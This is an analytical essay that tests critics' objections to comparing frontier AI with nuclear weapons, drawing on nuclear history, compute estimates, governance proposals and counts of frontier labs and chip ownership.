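# How Far Frontier AI Resembles Nuclear Weapons: Testing the Critics' Case Against the Analogy

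## What frontier AI and nuclear weapons are, and why they are compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A nuclear weapon is an explosive that gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms and, in later designs, also from fusing light ones. Scholars have compared the two for at least a decade, and politicians and AI executives now do so routinely. Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over at least fifty others, including comparisons to electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

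Many specialists think the analogy with nuclear weapons is misleading because AI is general-purpose, is built by private companies and spreads easily. They may be right on all three points and still overlook similarities. Few organisations can build a frontier model. Building one costs enormous sums and requires very large data centres, the chips come through a narrow supply chain, and some of the scientists involved have warned of catastrophe. Judging whether the critics understate these similarities partly requires measuring them, which takes some knowledge of how both technologies are made.

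### From ore to warhead

A state that wants a bomb starts with uranium ore, which is fairly common. But only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235, is difficult because the two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than one per cent. An enrichment plant has to exploit that small difference in mass over and over, which takes either a vast installation or very well-made centrifuges.

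The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which roughly 80 per cent, or 51 kilograms, was uranium-235. A kilogram of natural uranium holds only about 7 grams of uranium-235, so even a plant that wasted nothing would have had to process more than seven tonnes of natural uranium for that one weapon, and the wartime plants wasted a lot.

Another route uses a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms of plutonium. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are together called fissile material, and obtaining it is the hardest part of most weapons programmes.

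Designing the bomb can be easier. Physicists at Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, were so sure of their uranium bomb, which fired one piece of uranium into another, that they did not test it before it was used. They did test their plutonium bomb, which needed a more delicate design in which conventional explosives squeeze the metal from all sides at once. A state also needs a bomber or missile to carry the weapon.

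This process produces a stock of warheads. Each warhead works only once, and each additional one requires kilograms more fissile material. Reactors and enrichment plants also supply electricity and reactor fuel for civilian use.

### From chips to model weights

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the frontier. It needs AI chips (processors made for training and running large models), a data centre to house and cool them, electricity, researchers, and data, which are largely text, computer code and images. Training starts from a huge set of random numbers. The system uses them to predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the numbers encode a great deal about language and the world. Researchers then train the model further on tasks and feedback until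 it answers questions and carries out instructions.

Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, is the easiest of these inputs to count. (The word also covers the hardware that supplies it.) The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetical operation, and the total for a training run is a simple product:

*number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training*

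*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It puts Grok 3, the largest training run Berg and Ho knew of in July 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of those years, can in theory perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that, as Berg and Ho assume, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Training GPT-4 in that time would take about 6,000 chips, and Grok 3 about 115,000. At 10,200 watts per eight-chip server, the chips for Grok 3 would draw close to 150 megawatts, excluding cooling. These estimates are nearly a year and a half old, and the frontier has moved since.

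Training a frontier AI model produces a file of model weights, the numbers that training has settled on. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Copying the file costs almost nothing, whereas nobody can copy a warhead. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025), a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works and takes up this point from Sastry and colleagues, who found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights.

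After training ends, the lab uses the same chips to serve customers or to train the next model. In that respect, the chips are more like enrichment machines than uranium, although the literature usually compares them to uranium.

### Two short histories

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found evidence that neutrons split uranium atoms. Physicists in several countries soon saw that a bomb might be possible. In 1942 the US Army took charge of the American effort, called the Manhattan Project, in which Britain and Canada also took part. The project exploded a plutonium device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, less than seven years after the Berlin experiment.

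In June 1946 the United States proposed joint control of nuclear technology to the United Nations in the Baruch Plan. States would have surrendered the technology to an international body that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed. Hatz collects several explanations, including the onset of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and the Soviet view that the plan would make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. These four states and the United States make up the early nuclear club.

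The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was more modest. The five kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties agreed not to build any and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that they comply. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups in Hatz's review, argue that such a treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in preventing more states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

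The history of frontier AI is shorter. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two gaming chips. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Labs then began to train models to reason at length before answering, and to carry out long tasks as agents with software tools. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model not far behind the leading American models.

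As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. The leading models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also begun to solve famous problems in mathematics.

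AI has had no event like Hiroshima, and several works in Hatz's review give this as one reason why governments do not agree about the danger. The lack of such an event also leaves open which point in nuclear history to compare with the present. This choice of comparison date affects almost every verdict on the analogy. One state had the bomb in 1946 and five had it in 1964, so the same number of AI developers can seem large compared with 1946 or small compared with 1964. Hatz finds that early studies mostly drew on the years between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear test, while recent ones tend to draw on the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. She suspects that the most fitting date may change faster than researchers can publish.

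### Who makes the comparison, and for what

People in Washington who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually cite the Manhattan Project, and their purpose is usually to win a race. The most explicit example is the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI).

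The commissioners asked for government authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked for a "DX rating" for items that the AI industry needs, which is the top grade in the system the Pentagon uses to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The rating has a wartime precedent, since the Manhattan Project used a comparable one, as Berg and Ho note. The contracts look more like ordinary procurement on a large scale.

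The goal is also vaguer than the wartime one. The commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities" in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition combines two different targets, equalling people and surpassing the best of them. Observers in New Mexico could see in July 1945 that the project had worked, but it is hard to think of a single test that would show that AGI, so defined, had been achieved.

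Berg and Ho defined an "AI Manhattan Project" as one that the US government starts, that pools the private sector's chips, and that spends a share of national output like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak. They calculated that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It would need the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project, and they acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips. They also found that pooling existing chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, because American companies now divide the chips among themselves, whereas the Manhattan Project's resources were under single control.

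Three months after the commission's report, on 28 February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where wartime plants had enriched uranium for the bomb. Wright called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. The public radio station WPLN reported that he added that the United States must win this race as it won the first. His language was more martial than the event, in which more than a thousand scientists at nine national laboratories spent the day trying out commercial AI models on research problems, as the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes.

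President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), also likens a different kind of program to the Manhattan Project, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition". The order directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific datasets into a platform for research in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors, so far as existing appropriations allow. It does not give the government a monopoly over frontier models or make a weapon the goal. The comparison conveys urgency and national purpose, and one can accept it on those terms without believing that AI resembles a bomb.

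Others invoke the nuclear precedent to argue for restraining AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international oversight body modeled on the IAEA. Brockman was also the executive who appeared with Wright in Oak Ridge two years later, so the two groups using the analogy overlap. In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). She also warned that a third world war would involve the new technology, according to *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) from the Lithuanian outlet Lrytas. In November the current Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states for a worldwide framework on AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a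 year* (2026) reported.

In an interview for the Russian state agency, RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi doubted that anyone could govern AI in Russia, China and the United States as if it were a single thing. He would rather agree minimum guarantees with the leading AI companies, much as the agency works with Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation. That parallel is weaker than it sounds, because the IAEA inspects under agreements with states and Rosatom is state-owned.

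According to Hatz's summary, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the doctrine of mutual assured destruction to AI, arguing that rival states would hold back from seeking AI dominance because each could attack the other's data centres. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy but still finds one instructive. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier lab can decide in much the same way to release a model that might eventually help others harm millions.

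These uses lead to different policies. A government that regards AI as a weapon to monopolise will favour secrecy, priority contracts and blocking rivals' access to chips. A government that sees AI as a danger to limit jointly has to offer those rivals terms they can accept and verify, which the Baruch Plan did not manage. If AI is an ordinary technology, however powerful, product-safety law and liability may be enough. Hatz places the European Union's AI Act, which has its roots in product safety, outside the nuclear tradition.

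Hatz also argues that a comparison can be useful where the two cases differ, because we can learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. That seems right for scholarship, but a legislator who wants to copy a nuclear policy needs AI to resemble nuclear weapons in the property that policy depends on. Inspections are of little use unless inspectors can find the facilities, and control over chips works only while few firms can make them. A crash programme makes sense if arriving first brings a lasting advantage. AI could resemble nuclear weapons in one of these respects but not in the others.

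## Turning the critics' objections into claims that can be checked

Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly want to stop governments from copying nuclear policy, and they tend to argue by listing differences between AI and nuclear weapons. These lists are hard to weigh because a real difference may be irrelevant to the policy in question, or may have existed in 1968 but not in 1945.

### The case against the analogy

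In May 2023 a group of industry leaders and scientists ranked the danger from AI with that from nuclear war. Within weeks, two arms-control specialists, Afina and Lewis (2023), objected in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. They argued that the world had good reason to fear nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but saw "no hard scientific evidence" at that time of a catastrophic risk from AI. They added that nuclear weapons require ingredients such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect in tiny traces, whereas AI is software with uses throughout society. They therefore expected AI to be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as developers release more models openly. They acknowledged that training AI can take heavy investment and supercomputers, but did not ask whether the supercomputers might be a bottleneck too.

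Klyman and Piliero (2024) considered this in *AI and the A-bomb* and partly agreed. They wrote that both technologies need finite physical inputs and that few organisations have the compute to build advanced models. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. Yet Klyman and Piliero's main objection is that AI development is diffuse, "spanning tens of firms and countries", and they note that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two. These statements are consistent only if they refer to different sets of models. Dozens of organisations can build a notable model, but far fewer can build a leading one, and people who compare AI with the bomb usually mean the leading models.

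Klyman and Piliero also argue that a hard line separates peaceful from military nuclear work, while AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists with new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They seem right about AI, but they overstate the divide in nuclear technology. They call reprocessing, the separation of plutonium from spent fuel, unique to bomb-making, although France has done it for decades to make fuel for power stations. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it to weapons grade. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites because their materials and equipment can be used for weapons. Klyman and Piliero's stronger argument is that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly.

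The defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give the most orderly version of the critics' case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has uses in every sector, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They also argue that AI lacks an "excludable" input, meaning one that its holders can keep from everybody else. Advanced chips come closest. Taiwan's TSMC dominates their production, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. Horowitz and Kahn consider this concentration temporary and control over chips already incomplete. Smugglers have reportedly got chips into China, Chinese firms have strong incentives to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

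The critics' remaining argument is that even a crude bomb transforms a state's strategic position, whereas the strategic value of AI grows gradually as it performs better. They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give its creator a lasting lead and so make AI more like the bomb. This exception makes their claim hard to check now, because it depends on a system that nobody has released and that people define in different ways.

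In a short paper for a February 2026 roundtable, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues mainly that thresholds are harder to set for compute than for nuclear material (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Physics largely determines how much enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can define a "significant quantity" in advance. Nobody can confidently do the same for compute, because data and training methods also matter. Panda adds that states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, while private firms develop, make and distribute compute. AI may also never have a "Hiroshima moment", in which case it would spread more like electricity or aviation did.

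Later in 2026, Panda and the international relations scholar Christopher David LaRoche published a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the trouble with the nuclear-AI analogy. In a passage that Gibbons quotes, they argue that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that people can use and improve. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. They do not reject the comparison entirely. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) recommends nuclear history to people who want to verify limits on AI, chiefly because the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political.

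Gibbons also qualifies her comparison between a president's launch authority and a lab chief's power to release a model. A launch order kills people within the hour, while a released model causes harm later, when somebody misuses it. There may be time to act between the release and the harm, which a president's advisers would not have, but nobody can call back weights that are already public.

### What the defenders defend

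Critics usually attack the idea that nuclear policies will work for AI, but some defenders of the analogy claim much less. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, argues that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than to electrification or the Industrial Revolution because of its systemic risk, its need for coordination, and its early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Most of that list would also fit banking before 2008. Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recommends using Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons to help understand the threat from AI. One can agree with that and still oppose every nuclear-style policy proposed for AI.

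*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the most ambitious defence. According to Hatz, it has three parts: deterring rivals from a bid for dominance, keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors, and making the United States more competitive. Under the deterrence part, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states would threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Its Cold War namesake, mutual assured destruction, rested instead on each superpower's ability to destroy the other's society even after suffering a first strike. The closer nuclear precedent is probably the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

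For a threat to attack data centres to work, AI projects must depend on large facilities that a rival can find and damage, but AI need not be a weapon or have only one use. The most common objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology, therefore barely weakens this proposal, although an attack would do more harm because the same data centres serve ordinary customers. An objection that the facilities are hidden or scattered would weaken it much more.

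### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The philosopher Mary Hesse developed a useful vocabulary for such disputes in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her standard example compares the molecules of a gas with billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called such shared properties the positive analogy. Properties that are known not to be shared, such as the colours of billiard balls, form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties that we cannot yet place in either group. Scientists care most about the neutral analogy, because it suggests what to look for next.

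For AI and nuclear weapons, the positive analogy includes rivalry between great powers and the possibility of both peaceful and harmful use. The negative analogy includes the fact that people can copy model weights but not warheads. The neutral analogy includes whether export controls will hold and whether rivals will ever agree to inspections, which are the questions on which governments want guidance.

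Counting similarities between AI and nuclear weapons does not answer the critics' objections, because a shared property supports a conclusion about AI only if it helped cause the nuclear outcome. Hesse required this causal connection of arguments by analogy, and she also required that the new case not lack anything essential to it. High cost, for example, cannot by itself have kept the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, since North Korea, one of the world's poorer countries, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. So the enormous cost of both technologies is only weak evidence that few countries will have frontier AI.

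The rule also applies to differences. Horowitz and Kahn correctly stress that AI is not a weapon, but that difference does not affect whether chip controls can work, because a control on an input depends on who can make the input, not on what the buyer does with it.

The argument for chip controls is a good one to work through in full:

1. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, and few can make that material.
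2. Controls on fissile material helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low.
3. Nobody can train a frontier model without a great many AI chips, and few can make those chips.
4. Therefore controls on AI chips would keep the number of organisations with frontier AI low.

The second step is to identify why nuclear controls worked. Controls on fissile material worked partly because the material is indispensable and hard to make. They also worked because the amount a bomb needs hardly changes from year to year, inspectors can measure and trace the material, and a state that obtains one warhead cannot copy it. Other causes had little to do with the material itself. Panda, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, credits deterrence, American alliances and negotiated restraint alongside the inspection system. Several American allies could have built a bomb but relied on American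 protection instead.

Training requires chips, which are hard to make for now. But as methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less compute, and someone who steals a model's weights needs far fewer chips to run it than were needed to train it. The fourth step should therefore be limited to the claim that chip controls might restrict who trains the leading models while few suppliers can make the chips, but would do much less to stop others from matching last year's models or running stolen ones.

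Horowitz and Kahn nearly share this weaker conclusion. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members hold something that nobody can get elsewhere, and they accept that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up. The remaining dispute is over how much time the controls give and what a government could do with it. A government that expected decisive advances within two years would value a two-year delay far more highly than one that expected slow diffusion over decades.

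### Date, unit and counterpart

Even a careful argument of this kind depends on choices that writers often leave unstated, such as the date used for the comparison. Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, notes that experts and officials draw on the Manhattan Project, the brief American monopoly and the theory of Cold War deterrence. These belong to very different situations. No treaty or international inspectorate existed during the Manhattan Project or the American monopoly, but both existed by 1970.

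The critics' case benefits from comparing today's AI with nuclear weapons at a later stage of their history. Klyman and Piliero say that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, "isn't highly regulated" and "has not yet caused mass deaths", but both were true of nuclear weapons in July 1945. Afina and Lewis write that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable existential risk from early on, but the arsenals they cite date from the height of the Cold War, and scientists worked out the theory of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. The early nuclear years were also more uncertain than the contrast with AI suggests. When American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, analysts disagreed about whether it had been a bomb, and Panda notes that President Truman apparently still had doubts well after that year.

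Defenders of the analogy benefit from switching between periods. They take the small number of builders, the huge effort and the worried scientists from the 1940s, but for deterrence they turn to the 1960s, when both superpowers had arsenals that could survive an attack. According to Hatz, *Superintelligence Strategy* draws on both periods. This is legitimate if each argument stands alone, but a combined argument needs AI to be both a young technology with few builders and a mature one whose rival owners know they are vulnerable to each other. Writers can best avoid picking a convenient date by running each comparison at least twice, against 1945 or 1946 and against the treaty era. If the verdict changes, they have learned more about timing than about AI.

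The unit of counting matters as much. Klyman and Piliero's own figures make AI look dispersed when measured by the models firms have built, but concentrated when measured by each country's compute. For nuclear weapons, everybody counts states. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, but nobody lists it as a nuclear power, because it worked on the government's orders and with its money. Whether a frontier lab should count separately depends on whether it could go ahead without its government's money or consent. Counting firms for AI but states for nuclear weapons makes AI look more dispersed than it is. Counting only states may make AI look too concentrated, since a government that does not direct its labs does not hold their models as the United States held the bomb.

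The natural unit for inspection is the facility or the material inside it. Panda and McKeon object that writers on AI conflate two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA works within states to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Arms-control treaties let states check one another, through intrusive visits or, as with the nuclear test ban, remote sensors. A proposal to check what a company does with its data centre resembles the IAEA's work. An agreement between the United States and China to cap the size of training runs would resemble arms control, and would require each government to trust what it could see of the other's compute.

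The critics' contrasts also depend on which part of nuclear technology they compare with AI. The difference in generality is greatest when a critic compares all of AI, from translation to medical imaging, with the bomb alone. AI is still far more general than nuclear technology as a whole, which includes power stations and medical isotopes, but the difference is smaller. The difference in ownership shrinks even more, because although states monopolise weapons material, as Panda points out, private companies own many power reactors and the fuel in them.

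Defenders of the analogy also tend to apply it selectively, modelling the danger on nuclear weapons and the remedy on the oversight of civilian nuclear power. The IAEA has never controlled the warheads of the five recognised nuclear powers, so people who propose an "IAEA for AI" to restrain the leading states' most dangerous systems are asking for something the real IAEA does not do. The failed Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for their proposal.

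The comparison also depends on which nuclear harm is chosen as the counterpart. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from a Stanford security centre, calls the comparison with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack misleadingly simple and offers nuclear winter instead. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities dims the sun and crops fail far from any target, so most of the deaths are slow and indirect. That seems closer to the downstream harm that Gibbons describes. A critic who shows that AI cannot destroy a city instantly has therefore answered only the version of the analogy based on sudden attack.

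### What Hatz's review rescues

Hatz offers the broadest defence of the analogy's usefulness, while accepting most of the differences the critics point out. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, and followed up their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, engage properly with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI. These rules make sense for collecting lessons, but they also favour writers who already think nuclear history has lessons for AI. The 43 works therefore show how scholars use the analogy but provide very little evidence of how often it misleads them.

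Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. One covers the early years of a transformative technology, including attempts at secrecy and proposals for international control. Another is international security, where writers mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole but borrow from arms race theory. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined arms race theory with patent race theory and found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

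Another group of writers looks for models of international institutions. They return constantly to the IAEA, though most also stress how badly it fits. The last group takes lessons for domestic safety rules from nuclear power and other hazardous industries, such as incident reporting and laws that make the operator liable for an accident. Hatz calls this group quite optimistic, and its optimism probably has to do with comparing AI to power stations rather than weapons. A regulator can require a company to report accidents whether or not its product resembles a bomb.

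Her central finding is that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely similar. It gives people concepts for thinking about strategy, alerts them to policies that failed or would fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This answers critics who conclude that nuclear history offers no lessons simply because AI is different. The validity of Stafford and colleagues' model, for instance, depends on its assumptions about competition, not on how many ways AI differs from plutonium.

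The finding does not support the claim that a policy which worked for nuclear weapons will work for AI, and Hatz does not suggest that it does. Even the warnings depend on more similarity than she allows. Boudreaux and colleagues infer from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. That follows only if today's rivals would object for reasons like those of the Soviet Union. They probably would, but this is a claim about causes and needs evidence. The analogy can also widen debate about ambitious proposals without giving a reason to prefer one to another. The same history makes both international control and a crash programme thinkable, as the U.S.-China commission showed when it called for a new Manhattan Project.

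Whether nuclear weapons policies can be carried over to AI depends on the particular properties that critics say the two don't share. Most of these objections can be checked once the critics specify a quantity, a unit and a date.

| Critics' claim | Who makes it | What to compare | The critics are right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many organisations can build advanced AI | Klyman and Piliero | Frontier labs and their home states, against nuclear-armed states in 1946 and 1964 | Builders clearly outnumber the early nuclear club in the same unit |
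| The barrier to entry is low | Horowitz and Kahn | Spending as a share of national output, against the Manhattan Project at its peak | A mid-sized company or country could pay for a frontier model |
| AI is intangible and hard to contain | Afina and Lewis | Size and power use of frontier data centres, against wartime plants and later enrichment sites | A developer could hide a frontier training run |
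| AI has no input that its holders can deny to others | Horowitz and Kahn | Suppliers at each stage, and the years a rival needs to replace them, for chips and for enriched uranium | A determined state can soon smuggle or make enough chips |
| The present concentration is temporary | Horowitz and Kahn | The falling cost of matching an older model, against the cost of staying at the frontier | Followers reach the frontier itself and not only last year's level |
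| Private firms lead AI, whereas states led nuclear weapons | Klyman and Piliero | Who pays, and who can block a sale or release, in 1942–46 and now | Governments have little say over what frontier labs build and release |
| There is no hard evidence of catastrophic risk | Afina and Lewis | Possible deaths and the quality of the evidence, for one 1945 bomb, a Cold War arsenal and a frontier model | Tests and incidents still give no good evidence of a route to mass deaths |
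| The world does not agree about AI's dangers as it did after Hiroshima | Several works in Hatz's review | What physicists said and withheld before August 1945, against what AI researchers say and withhold now | Physicists already agreed far more before Hiroshima than AI researchers do today |

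## Counting who can build frontier AI and who could build the bomb

Klyman and Piliero claim that AI development spans "tens of firms and countries," but the count depends on how close to the frontier a developer has to be and on whether one counts companies or states.

### From one nuclear power to nine

The United States was the only country with the bomb for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet test in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, bringing the total to five in 19 years. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Of the other four, India first tested in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, while Israel, which has never acknowledged having the bomb, probably built its first in the late 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

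American leaders had expected many more. In March 1963, when four states had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. His forecast was plausible, because Sweden, West Germany, Japan and a fair number of other industrial countries could probably have built a bomb within a decade or so, though they decided against it. Many more states could have built the bomb than did, so comparing the few that did with the many companies that could build some sort of advanced AI exaggerates the contrast.

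### Three labs or twenty-two

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, since 2023 has come from the United States.

Gul's main point, however, is that China has dozens of companies making competitive models. The article names 15 of them, alongside seven American developers. One is Meituan, a food-delivery company, which released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. These companies are the best evidence for the critics' view, though some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. LongCat and a model family from the phone maker Xiaomi rose high in the rankings on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers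 buy access to models, but those rankings measure use, which depends on price as well as ability.

Better evidence comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no obvious motive to flatter Chinese labs. CAISI (2025) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and reported that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier and the frontier for open-weight models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If the frontier is defined as the three best models, it included a Chinese lab that week but not Google.

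The number of labs therefore grows quickly as the definition loosens. There are three if only the leaders count, and at least six if labs within about eight months of them also count, which adds Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Gul's full list has 22. The number of countries rises only from one to two. Companies in France, South Korea and elsewhere also train large models, but none has led Epoch's index. The two countries dominate even a generous list. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, gives 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones.

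Assigning labs to countries takes some judgement. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Epoch counts Google's models as American because Google is an American company. That makes sense if the question is which government has the most power over the company, but it may understate what Britain could do alone. British physicists worked on the Manhattan Project, and after Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, their knowledge helped Britain become the third nuclear power.

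The figure of "tens of firms" is right if advanced AI is defined loosely, but "tens of countries" is wrong for anything near the frontier. About as many countries have built frontier AI as had built the bomb between 1945 and 1952, and fewer than had built it by 1964.

### Who owns the compute

Another approach is to count the owners of AI chips, using sales records and company disclosures. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* lists Google as the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022.

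Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every owner's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal owners score 1,000. Google's 25 per cent contributes 25², or 625. The other four companies hold 46 per cent between them, which adds 4 × 11.5², or 529, if they split it evenly. If ten owners share the remaining 29 per cent equally, they add about 84, bringing the total to roughly 1,240. A less even split among the four would raise the total to at most about 1,775, so long as Google stays the largest. The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this measure compute is no more concentrated than many ordinary industries.

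Counting by state gives a different result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used public data on more than 500 systems, estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute. Counting by ownership gives a similar result, because the five companies with 71 per cent are all American. If ten other countries hold one per cent each, the index is 75² + 15² + 10, or 5,860.

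These figures probably leave out many of the chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips smuggled through 2025 had the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, which would be about a third of all the compute in China. If China's 15 per cent share omits all of these chips, its holdings would be 50 per cent larger than counted. That would raise its share to 21 per cent and lower the American share to 70 per cent.

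| Unit | Shares assumed, in per cent | Share of the top three | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that own chips | Google 25; four others 11.5 each; ten more 2.9 each | 48% | 1,240 |
| States | United States 75; China 15; ten more 1 each | 91% | 5,860 |
| States, with smuggled chips added | United States 70; China 21; ten more 0.9 each | 92% | 5,300 |

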